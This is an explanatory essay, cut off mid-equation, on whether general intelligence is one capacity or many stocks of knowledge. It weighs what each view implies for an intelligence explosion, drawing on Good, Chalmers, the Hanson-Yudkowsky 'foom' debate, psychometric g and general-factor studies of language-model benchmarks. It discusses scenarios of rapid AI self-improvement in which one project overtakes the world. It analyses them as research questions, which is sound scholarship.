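# General intelligence as one capacity or many stocks of knowledge, and what follows for rapid self-improvement

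## The argument for an intelligence explosion and where the dispute enters

An intelligence explosion is a predicted feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems at a growing rate, until machines are far more capable than humans. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about it ever since, often under the name "the singularity".

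Much of that argument concerns the nature of intelligence. On the single-capacity view, intelligence is largely one general ability, so improving it improves performance in most domains. A machine that becomes a better thinker then becomes a better chemist, strategist and designer of machines. On the many-stocks view, intelligence is a collection of separate skills, tools and bodies of knowledge, and a mind has to acquire each of them. People who hold the single-capacity view find rapid self-improvement natural, while those who hold the many-stocks view find it rather odd.

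### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. His reasoning fits into one short paragraph, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes. Set out in numbered steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. There will be a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
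2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine will design better machines than any person could.
4. A better machine is also a better designer of machines, so each generation will build one better than itself.
5. So machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

The dispute enters at step 4. Steps 1 to 3 do not require intelligence to be one thing. A machine assembled from ten thousand unrelated programs, each better than the best human at one activity, would meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence, and one of those programs would design machines. Step 4 also requires each new machine to be better than the last at designing machines. If the machine designs a successor that excels at chemistry and music but is no better at design, the chain of improvements ends after one link, even though the successor is better in some sense. Good does not argue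 for this step and writes only that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Chalmers does argue for the missing assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It is the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also lists ways in which it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers, as in the example of the musical chemist. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain yields 5% at the next generation, 2.5% at the one after, and so on. The total gain from that series would be about 21%, even if it continued forever. So someone can fully accept the single-capacity view and still expect no explosion.

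Chalmers then restates the argument in terms of any self-amplifying capacity G, without using the word "intelligence". A capacity is self-amplifying if a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it. If people can build a machine with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1, that machine can build one with at least δ² times the human level, and the nth generation reaches at least δⁿ times. With δ at 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate for G.

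A capacity H that people care about, such as doing science, explodes along with G only if G "loosely tracks" H. This means that for any level of H, there is a level of G above which every system has at least that much H. Chalmers says that whether a given capacity meets this condition is a substantive question, and he thinks science more plausibly meets it than happiness does.

The restatement does not answer the many-stocks objection, but it shows which claim the objection must dispute. A critic can grant that programming ability will explode but deny that skill in medicine, war or business will rise with it. The restatement also helps the defender, because these skills need to track programming ability only within one type of machine that people can build. Evidence about human minds alone therefore cannot refute the claim.

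Three years before the famous paper, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the process more concretely. Engineers might start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with that of a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce "the baby Newton and better". This passage treats intelligence as a single capacity that increases with spending. But in the next step, people educate the machine and teach it its own construction before asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Even in Good's account, then, the machine's capacity does not supply the knowledge it needs.

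Good also considered that machines might hit a ceiling and combine "a modicum of intelligence" with an immense memory. Such machines would still transform research and trading, and would translate languages and write music at great speed, though mostly without inspiration. He thought such a ceiling was unlikely, and guessed that the whole development would arrive in 1978.

### Three meanings of "general"

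Both sides talk about "general" intelligence, a term that covers at least three different claims. It can mean that whoever does well on one test tends to do well on others, that one learning method can acquire any skill, or that one system is already competent in many domains. People easily confuse these claims, probably because humans seem to offer some evidence for all three, but one can be true of a simple machine when the others are not.

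Suppose a program with fixed routines for ten board games is installed on computers of different speeds. The copies on faster computers look further ahead and win more often at all ten games, so scores on the games correlate strongly across the copies. But no copy can learn anything or do anything except play board games.

Next, suppose a program could learn any skill from enough examples, and each copy gets a month of training, split in varying proportions between French and chess. The learning method is fully general, but copies that spend more time on French spend less on chess. Scores in the two subjects therefore correlate negatively across copies, and no copy knows more than two subjects.

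Finally, a box could contain programs for navigation, tax returns, weather forecasting and a hundred other jobs, each hand-written by a different team. It would be competent in many domains but would learn nothing. Among several such boxes, the one with the best navigation program need not have the best tax program.

Evidence for one of these claims is therefore weak evidence for another. Many intelligence researchers accept a general factor, or g, a single statistical score that accounts for much of the variation across different tests. Chalmers mentions this in support of treating intelligence as measurable. But g concerns correlated scores, and Chalmers warns that correlations found among people need not hold among artificial systems. Step 4 of Good's argument requires something closer to a general learning method. Someone must also be able to improve that method, and the improvement must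 help with machine design as well as elsewhere.

### Intelligence as one capacity

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued these two views in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some later material. They use "foom" for a local explosion, meaning an intelligence explosion inside one project that overtakes the rest of the world within a short time.

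Yudkowsky's side of the debate rests on a notion of intelligence that he spelled out afterwards in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), where he equates intelligence with "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization is the power to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had this power only on a chessboard, so its optimization was not cross-domain. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also produces designs of every kind, but it is less efficient than the engineer because it takes far more time and computation. On this account, a mind improves when it hits narrower targets across a wider range of domains using less computation.

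The definition combines two of the meanings of "general", since the human engineer is both competent in many fields and able to learn new ones. But Yudkowsky does not rely much on it. He treats any definition he offers as part of his own theory, and for debate he accepts "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains", which can play chess, price bonds and invent guns.

The argument depends more on a claim about history. In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky argues that people have used knowledge to produce more knowledge for thousands of years, while the human brain has stayed more or less fixed. People invented writing and science, but nobody could redesign a prefrontal cortex. An AI with access to its own code could improve the machinery that does its thinking, and all its later thinking would benefit. The single-capacity view matters most at this step, because improving that machinery would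 help much more if it serves all domains than if most of what a mind can do comes from what it has learned.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the other defender whom critics usually address. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, counts Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Chalmers's paper as the leading philosophical defences. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Like Good's definition, this leaves open whether one ability or a thousand produces the performance. But when Bostrom discusses speed, he treats intelligence as a single growing quantity, whose rate of change equals the design effort going into a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement.

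### Intelligence as many stocks

Critics who think intelligence comes in many pieces disagree about what the pieces are. For Hanson they are modules, components of a mind or program that each do one kind of task. A 2010 post in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky compares a mind to a city. By Hanson's rough estimate, New York and its surroundings held over 30% of the value of all developed-world real estate in 2002, yet nobody understands at a deep level why the city works so well. Few people would believe someone who promised a mathematical theory of cities that would make one new city suddenly worth more than all the others, because a good city comes mostly from "getting lots of details right". Hanson thinks minds, like cities, are vast structures with parts so intricately interdependent that they improve best gradually.

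Hanson also cites the case of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team on that plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much, since useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributes the failure to weak feedback, because too little of what the team produced increased its own abilities. The case is evidence against the view that a good set of tools can start rapid self-improvement unaided, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that can alter its own thinking,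 which Engelbart's team could not do.

The writer Magnus Vinding argues that the human ability to achieve goals rests on an enormous range of tools, cultural practices and practical knowledge, much of it unwritten. In his view, the brain is one tool among many, and a better brain would achieve rather little without the rest.

In the 1980s, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. It made some progress and then stalled. According to Hanson, Lenat concluded that researchers overrate architecture and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. This belief led him to build Cyc, a very large store of hand-coded knowledge.

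Some of these variants would hinder an explosion more than others. Facts are easy to copy, and Lenat expected that a system with enough of them could begin to read and learn for itself, so on his version the obstacle might disappear suddenly. Reading quickly helps much less when the missing knowledge is unwritten know-how. Hanson's modules present a different obstacle, because a designer who changes one may disrupt others that depend on it.

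### The "betterness" comparison

In 2011 Hanson argued that hoping for one grand theory of intelligence was odd, like hoping for a comprehensive theory of "betterness". He allowed that theories of betterness can exist but thought them unlikely to add much power, since someone who wants a better car still has to learn about cars.

A commenter on the blog objected that the comparison fails because a better cup of tea, a better car and a better planet have no mechanism in common, so a theory of betterness would have nothing to describe. But intelligent behaviour may well have common mechanisms, and improving those would raise performance at many tasks together.

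The objection is fair, since Hanson's comparison persuades only readers who already suspect that "intelligence", like "betterness", is a label for doing well at many unrelated things. But the commenter shows only that a common mechanism is possible. Such a mechanism could still be very hard to improve, as another commenter suggested with the example of a complicated computer game, which could probably be made to run 20% better, but only with a great deal of work. Whether human or artificial minds have such a mechanism, and how much of their performance it explains, are empirical questions.

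### Three predictions

"Intelligence explosion" also covers several predictions, and people who reject one often accept another. *Against the singularity hypothesis* separates a quantity that grows (general intelligence, in the version Thorstad examines), the claim that its growth accelerates, and the claim that this leads to a discontinuity in human history. The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky divides slightly differently, into whether growth accelerates, over what timescale, and where it happens.

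**Growth accelerates.** Each improvement makes the next one larger or brings it sooner. This can happen without any gain in intelligence if the designers only think faster, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose that designers double the speed of computers every two years, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole infinite series finishes within four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before infinity.

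In 2008 Yudkowsky defined a "fast" intelligence explosion as one that takes weeks or hours. Chalmers allows decades for the step from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, and decades more for the step to superintelligence, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. He therefore defends an intelligence explosion, but not the timescale of weeks or hours that makes it so alarming.

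Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion to happen inside one project, producing a single AI far smarter than anything else around. He noted that most critics objected to the claim that it would be fast, whereas Hanson objected to the claim that it would be local. Hanson does not object to rapid growth itself, and Yudkowsky cites Hanson's forecast that the world economy could come to double every month to every year. But Hanson doubts that one team could pull away from everyone else, and he argued this again in 2014.

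The many-stocks view bears most heavily on this last prediction. If ability consists of thousands of separate stocks of knowledge, a project would have to gather or rebuild many that the rest of the world together already has before it could overtake the world. The same view leaves much more room for acceleration, since improvements in many separate trades can speed one another up across the economy.

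## Why human test scores rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to remember long strings of digits, picture a rotated shape correctly and do arithmetic quickly. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and it is the most obvious human evidence for the single-capacity view. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern, but people disagree about its cause. According to one rival explanation, a thousand unrelated parts can produce the same pattern.

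### From test scores to a general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. To find it, take each person's distance from the average on both tests (x on one, y on the other), multiply the two distances, and add up the products for everyone. Dividing by the spread of the scores then removes the effect of the units:

r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

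Suppose three pupils score 2 above average, average and 2 below in French, and 1 above, 1 above and 2 below in mathematics. Multiplying each pupil's two deviations from average gives 2, 0 and 4, which add up to 6. The squared deviations add up to 8 in French and 6 in mathematics, so the correlation, r, is 6/√(8 × 6), or about 0.87. If r were near 0, a pupil's French mark would hardly help anyone guess the mathematics mark.

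The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out such correlations in 1904 for English schoolchildren, some of them at a village school a hundred yards from his house. He collected marks and teachers' opinions, and he also tested how finely the children could tell apart tones, shades and weights. These are his results from a preparatory school, before any correction for errors of measurement:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
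|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Oddly enough, musical ability goes more closely with classics than with telling tones apart.

The correlations also decrease in a regular order, as one would expect if each measure depended on one common factor plus something specific to that measure. The correlation between two measures would then be the product of their separate correlations with the factor, so certain products of correlations in the table should match. For instance, the classics–maths correlation times the French–music correlation is 0.40, and the classics–music correlation times the French–maths correlation is 0.42.

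Spearman concluded that different branches of intellectual activity share a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". His wording allowed for a group of functions, which is roughly what later critics proposed. He also thought dissimilar tests shared almost nothing else, which turned out to be too simple. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a hierarchy with g at the top, group factors such as verbal and spatial ability below it, and narrower abilities below those.

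Factor analysis is a family of methods for summarising a table like Spearman's. In a simple version, the researcher rescales every test so that its scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Ten tests then have a total variance of 10. A computer finds the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most from person to person, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The variance of this sum is the first eigenvalue, and dividing it by 10 gives the share of the total variance that one number can capture.

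If every pair of n tests correlates at r, the best weights are equal and the first eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r. With no correlation, the eigenvalue is 1, so the "general" factor captures no more variance than a single test. For Spearman's six measures, the eigenvalue is about 4.1, or 68% of the variance.

Broader samples and test batteries usually give the general factor a smaller share of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts that share at 40 to 50%, with an average correlation between human tests of 0.45 to 0.50. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a range of 40 to 60%. Method may explain part of the difference, because the calculation above includes a little of the variance unique to each test. Ten tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5 give 55% by this calculation, but 50%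 if the analyst first removes that unique variance.

When all the correlations between test scores are positive, there is always, mathematically, a general factor (g) of some size. So finding g adds no evidence beyond those correlations.

### One cause behind all the tests

The simplest explanation is that all the tests partly measure the same thing. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares the tests to mediocre thermometers. If someone carries the thermometers from place to place, their readings rise and fall together because the temperature causes them all, and factor analysis of the readings would recover the temperature.

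Psychologists have proposed many candidates for the mental equivalent. Spearman suggested mental energy, and Arthur Jensen, g's best-known later defender, suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain's processing. Others favour working memory (the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds) or brain size. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, agree that such things matter a lot to intelligence but note that none is generally accepted as the single cause. The lack of agreement after a century of research counts somewhat against the single-cause explanation but doesn't rule it out, since people also measured temperature long before they understood heat.

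The alternative is that g works like an economic index, which may be a very informative summary of how companies are doing but does not cause any of them to prosper. The other main explanations all treat g this way.

### Thomson's pool of elements

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson began attacking Spearman's interpretation in 1916, at first with experiments using dice. Suppose a mind contains 1,000 small elements, and a person's skill at one is unrelated to their skill at any other. Thomson called these elements "bonds" and declined to say what they were. Suppose also that each test uses a random half of them, and that a person's score is the sum of their skill at those elements.

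Suppose a vocabulary test uses 500 elements drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, and an arithmetic test does the same. About 250 elements will be common to both tests. These shared elements push both scores in the same direction, while the rest affect only one score. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number each test uses, which is 250/500, or 0.5. More generally, *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives the expected correlation between two tests that draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the pool as √(p₁p₂).

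With ten such tests, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so one factor accounts for 55% of the variance. That factor is about as large as the general factor in human data, even though the simulated mind has no single general capacity.

Hanson relies on the same idea when he says that most mental tasks need many modules, so a common factor would appear even if the modules varied independently. He is right only if the tasks share many of their modules. If each test drew on a tenth of the modules, any two tests would correlate at 0.1, and one factor would explain only 19% of the variance across ten tests. To match human scores by random sampling, each test has to use nearly half of the mind's modules. That is hard to reconcile with modules that each do one kind of task.

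Tredoux objects that Thomson has assumed general ability under another name. If any element can contribute to any test, the pool is "a conjectured reservoir of general intelligence sliced and diced into pieces". The objection has some merit, because the total quality of a person's 1,000 elements correlates with every test at about 0.71, and that total could reasonably be called general ability.

The two accounts differ on what it takes to raise that ability, which is what matters for self-improvement. In the account with many elements, improving one element by a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread between people) raises scores on the tests that use it by about 0.045 of a standard deviation, and scores on the other tests do not change. Raising every score substantially would require either improving hundreds of elements separately or making a change that slightly improves all 1,000,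 and such a change would be acting as a single cause.

Tredoux has another objection that I think no version of the pool answers easily.

Hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so a mind cannot solve them just by activating more elements at once. Something also has to coordinate the steps, and any explanation of general intelligence has to include it.

Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised empirical objections to Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, though a narrow test should use few elements. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, though the two tasks should share most of their elements, whereas scores for scanning a picture and scanning one's memory correlate highly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which is hard to explain if abilities draw on a widely shared pool,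 because damage to the pool should lower them all a little. Hanson's modules can explain this more easily. Van der Maas and colleagues, who summarised these objections in 2017, doubted that all the factual claims behind them were robust.

### Overlapping processes

In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a newer version of the sampling idea, called process overlap theory. In their account, nearly all tests require some executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, while only some tests require specialised processes for words or shapes.

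Test scores can rise together even if the tests share only a few processes. Suppose that every test uses the same ten executive processes and ten others of its own, all varying independently. Any two tests then share half their processes and correlate at 0.5, as in Thomson's example, but without any test having to use half the mind. Kovacs and Conway add that executive processes act as bottlenecks, so someone who loses track of the question will get it wrong no matter how large their vocabulary is.

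Process overlap treats g as an index, as Thomson's pool does, but it fits the single-capacity view better. Improving those ten processes would raise every score at once, though the gains would shrink as the specialised processes began to limit scores.

### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues offered an explanation in which the abilities need have nothing in common at the start. They compare a mind to a lake. In a healthy lake, the water quality, the plants and the fish may all be good together because each supports the others, without any single "lake quality" behind them. Likewise, a better memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They call this mutualism, and they borrow its equation from ecology:

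dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the ceiling it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ measures how much ability j helps ability i. The first term describes growth that levels off at the ceiling, and the second adds up the help from all the other abilities.

They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew the ceiling for each ability independently of the others. With no mutual help between abilities (every M at zero), the abilities of the simulated adults did not correlate, but when every M was 0.05, they correlated at close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The results looked almost the same as in the second case when they instead used correlated ceilings and no mutual help, as a single-cause explanation would suggest.

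The equation also gives the size of the spillovers. Growth stops when each ability equals its own ceiling plus the boost it gets from the others. If every ceiling is 3 and every M is 0.05, each ability ends up at 12. Raising one ceiling by 1 increases that ability by about 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by about 0.19, a sixth as much.

If every M exceeds 1/15, the abilities in this example grow without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues exclude this case as unrealistic for people, but it matters to the dispute over intelligence explosions. It shows that separate abilities can grow without limit, even without a general capacity, if they strengthen each other enough.

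Some direct evidence supports mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* describes a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started out reasoning better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than a model with a single g. However, the study was observational, so something else, such as better schooling, might have driven both gains.

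### What correlations and predictions leave open

More data of the same kind would probably not decide between these explanations. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, compared Thomson's model with Spearman's and found them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. Some versions of mutualism also match a one-factor model exactly. A set of research notes, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), suggests a possible way to tell factors from sampled elements. If three factors produce the scores on ten tests, people's expected scores must lie in a three-dimensional space, but a thousand elements would not restrict the scores in this way. The notes present this as an idea to try, and it may not work.

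Correlations between people's test scores also miss whatever people have in common. If everyone had an equally good general method of learning, that method could account for most of what humans achieve and still contribute nothing to g, because it would not vary between people. So even finding no g at all would not refute the single-capacity view in the form that Good's argument needs.

Defenders of g have two better arguments than the correlations alone. One is that g predicts outcomes outside of tests. Krakauer lists job performance across many occupations, educational attainment and health, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* adds income and longevity. This is strong evidence against the crudest many-stocks view, on which skill at one thing would not predict skill at another. It is weaker evidence for a single cause, because an index that combines many separate abilities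 can also predict very well.

The other argument is that different test batteries yield nearly the same factor. Krakauer cites work in which the general factors from independently constructed batteries correlated above 0.95. This would be surprising if g depended on which tests a psychologist chose, but Thomson's pool produces much the same agreement. When each test draws on a random half of the pool, the total scores from two separate batteries correlate at 0.91 with ten tests in each battery and at 0.95 with twenty. Large batteries agree because each one samples most of the pool many times over.

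### What happens when people train

Interventions can help distinguish these explanations where correlations cannot, because a researcher changes one thing and measures what else changes. Psychologists call an improvement in one task caused by learning another "transfer", or "far transfer" when the tasks have little in common. Under the single-cause explanation, anything that raises the underlying capacity should raise scores on all the tests that depend on it. Under Thomson's explanation, improving a few elements should barely change scores on other tests. Mutualism predicts modest transfer that takes time to develop.

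If practice on one test does not raise scores on others, that alone does not refute the single-cause explanation. The practice may have raised one score without changing the underlying capacity, just as warming a thermometer by hand raises the reading without heating the room. But the lack of transfer does count against the hope that people can build up a general capacity by exercising it.

The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet tested that hope in several meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) summarizes their findings. Working-memory training improved children's performance on other memory tasks by nearly half a standard deviation, but the gain on more distant skills, such as reasoning and mathematics, was only about 0.12 standard deviations. Chess lessons seemed to do better, with an average gain of about a third of a standard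 deviation in school subjects and cognitive tests. The average gain from music lessons was about 0.16.

Across all three kinds of training, the better studies, which gave the comparison group another new and engaging activity, found far transfer close to zero. Hardly any of the chess studies did this, so their gains may reflect excitement or expectation more than chess. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that transfer is often weak and limited to related abilities, but they reply that weak and scattered links between abilities are enough to produce the positive manifold. Mutualism can therefore still explain g, but getting better at one thing is unlikely to make a person much better at everything.

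All this training changes what a brain has practised but leaves its basic machinery much the same. Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that could rewrite its own basic machinery, which no human study comes close to testing. Whether training transfers more widely in language models than in people is a separate question.

Schooling has a much larger effect on test scores than chess or music does. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), pooled 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. They separated three research designs, because people who score higher also tend to stay in school longer, and a simple comparison would confuse cause and effect:

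- Studies that took account of an earlier intelligence score found a gain of about 1.2 IQ points for each extra year of education.
- Studies of policy changes, such as a rise in the school-leaving age, found about 2.1 points.
- Studies that compared children of nearly the same age on either side of a school-entry cutoff found about 5.2 points.

The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so even the smallest of these estimates would add up to a large gain over several years of schooling, if each year adds as much as the last. But school teaches many things at once, and a pupil who separately improves at vocabulary, arithmetic and following written instructions will get a higher total score, so the gain doesn't by itself show that education increases a general capacity.

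Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tried to tell these possibilities apart in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (2015). They used records of 1,091 people in Scotland who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at about 70. They compared a model in which education raised the later scores only by raising g with models in which it acted on particular tests directly. In the model that fitted best, education affected particular tests directly and had no effect through g.

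The result favours the many-stocks view of education, in which school raises people's general scores mainly by teaching them many separate things. But it comes from one group of people born in 1936, and nobody assigned them to more or less schooling. It also relies on a single test at age 11 to account for earlier differences between them, and by then they had already spent several years at school.

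## Whether AI models show a general factor

Researchers can apply the same method to AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. The calculations are the same as for schoolchildren. This work mostly concerns large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, and this tendency is even stronger than it is in people.

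This evidence bears on an intelligence explosion more directly than human g does, because Good's argument only requires that skills go together in some type of machine that people can build. But a large factor can have uninteresting causes. For example, eighty programs that are only lists of memorised answers could produce one. If the shortest list held a random 10% of the answers to every benchmark, the next held 11%, and so on up to 89%, each program would score close to its own percentage on every benchmark, and one factor would account for nearly all the differences between programs. None of the programs could answer a question missing from its list.

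### How large the factor is

In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac collected scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variants of one another and would have inflated the sample, so they removed near-copies, partly by comparing the models' names letter by letter, which left 591. The twelve tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading and factual knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors beneath it but found only one, which combined reading with factual knowledge.

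A later study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), analysed the scores of 156 models on ten harder benchmarks, which ranged from competition mathematics to operating a computer through typed commands. It found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with that factor at 0.77 or more.

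Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing. Nineteen of the models had scores on the same five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these models' scores on those five. That figure includes a little of the variance unique to each test, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two figures.

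Part of the gap between machines and people comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so they can take tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, and longer tests have less random error to weaken the correlations. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also rather alike. None measured spatial ability, and the three composites of factual knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so including all three was close to counting one test three times. Even so, 0.63 is slightly above the 0.55 to 0.60 that they give for the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test.

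### Why all the scores rise at once

Later models are better at almost everything, because developers build each one to beat the last. Pooling old and new models therefore raises every correlation between benchmarks. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. All the correlations on the five-benchmark set remained positive, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. So time explains some of the factor but not most of it, unless progress was too uneven for a straight line to correct for it well.

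Size has a similar effect. Larger models have more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and they tend to score higher on everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 and dropped to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. The first eigenvalue's share of the total variance fell from about 62% to about 49%. These lower figures happen to be close to the usual ones for people.

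Kearns concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a stand-in for model size, which seems too strong. Size and the factor correlated at only 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's data, and Kearns's figures for models would fall well below the human ones only if the average correlation dropped by nearly half. Someone who wants to measure a model's abilities can reasonably treat size as a nuisance, since it is a design feature and not an ability. But if one design choice raises every score at once, that is roughly what the single-capacity view predicts, much as some psychologists have proposed brain size as a cause of g.

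Larger models usually learn from more text as well. A larger model may reason better, remember more, or both, and a test score alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

Krakauer also points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. Overlap by itself would not produce a general factor, because whatever all the models share cannot make one score higher than another. Differences in the amount of text could produce one, because web text covers many subjects. A developer who collects twice as much gets more law, medicine and history together, so a model would improve at all three even if it learned each separately.

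Developers also work on many benchmarks at once. They know which ones their customers and rivals watch, and a company with enough money and skilled staff can work on all of them in the same year. If some companies have far more money and skilled staff than others, their models will lead on most benchmarks, even if each improvement required separate work. Krakauer identifies both time and effort as problems but corrects only for time.

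### Whether the factor has weakened

The bundles may be coming apart. Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, using four of the five benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

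The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Krakauer, they do especially well at tasks that reward a long search, such as competition mathematics, and this adds a second dimension alongside general knowledge.

But the 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is very weak evidence for anything. Four completely unrelated benchmarks scored on four models would, by chance, give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer accepts that the data are too few to confirm a second factor.

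The fall in the first component's share before reasoning models arrived has somewhat better support. On the five-benchmark set, the first component explained 92% of the variance in the second period and 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies first following the same recipe of larger models and more text, then beginning to specialise.

The decline could also occur because the models became more alike in general ability. For example, if a common factor accounts for 80% of the variance in each of four tests, the tests correlate at 0.8. If the spread in that factor halves, its variance falls to a quarter. With everything else unchanged, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the first component's share of the variance falls from 85% to about 63%, though the models depend on general ability exactly as before. Something like this may have happened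 here, since the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models score near the top of a test, their scores have little room to differ, which can weaken its correlations with other tests.

Krakauer also looks at what remains of the scores after subtracting the first component. On the five-benchmark set, seven of the ten correlations between these remainders are negative, and the average is −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a set of trade-offs, such as knowledge against code, but most of it follows from arithmetic. The first component is close to an equally weighted sum of the five scores, so each model's five remainders add up to nearly zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

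The exceptions are that competition mathematics remains positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. This looks like the human pattern, with narrower groups of abilities beneath a general factor.

### One number or several

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that summarises each model in one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index exists for a practical reason. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so old and new models often have no recent test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which places all models and benchmarks on one scale with this equation:

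score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

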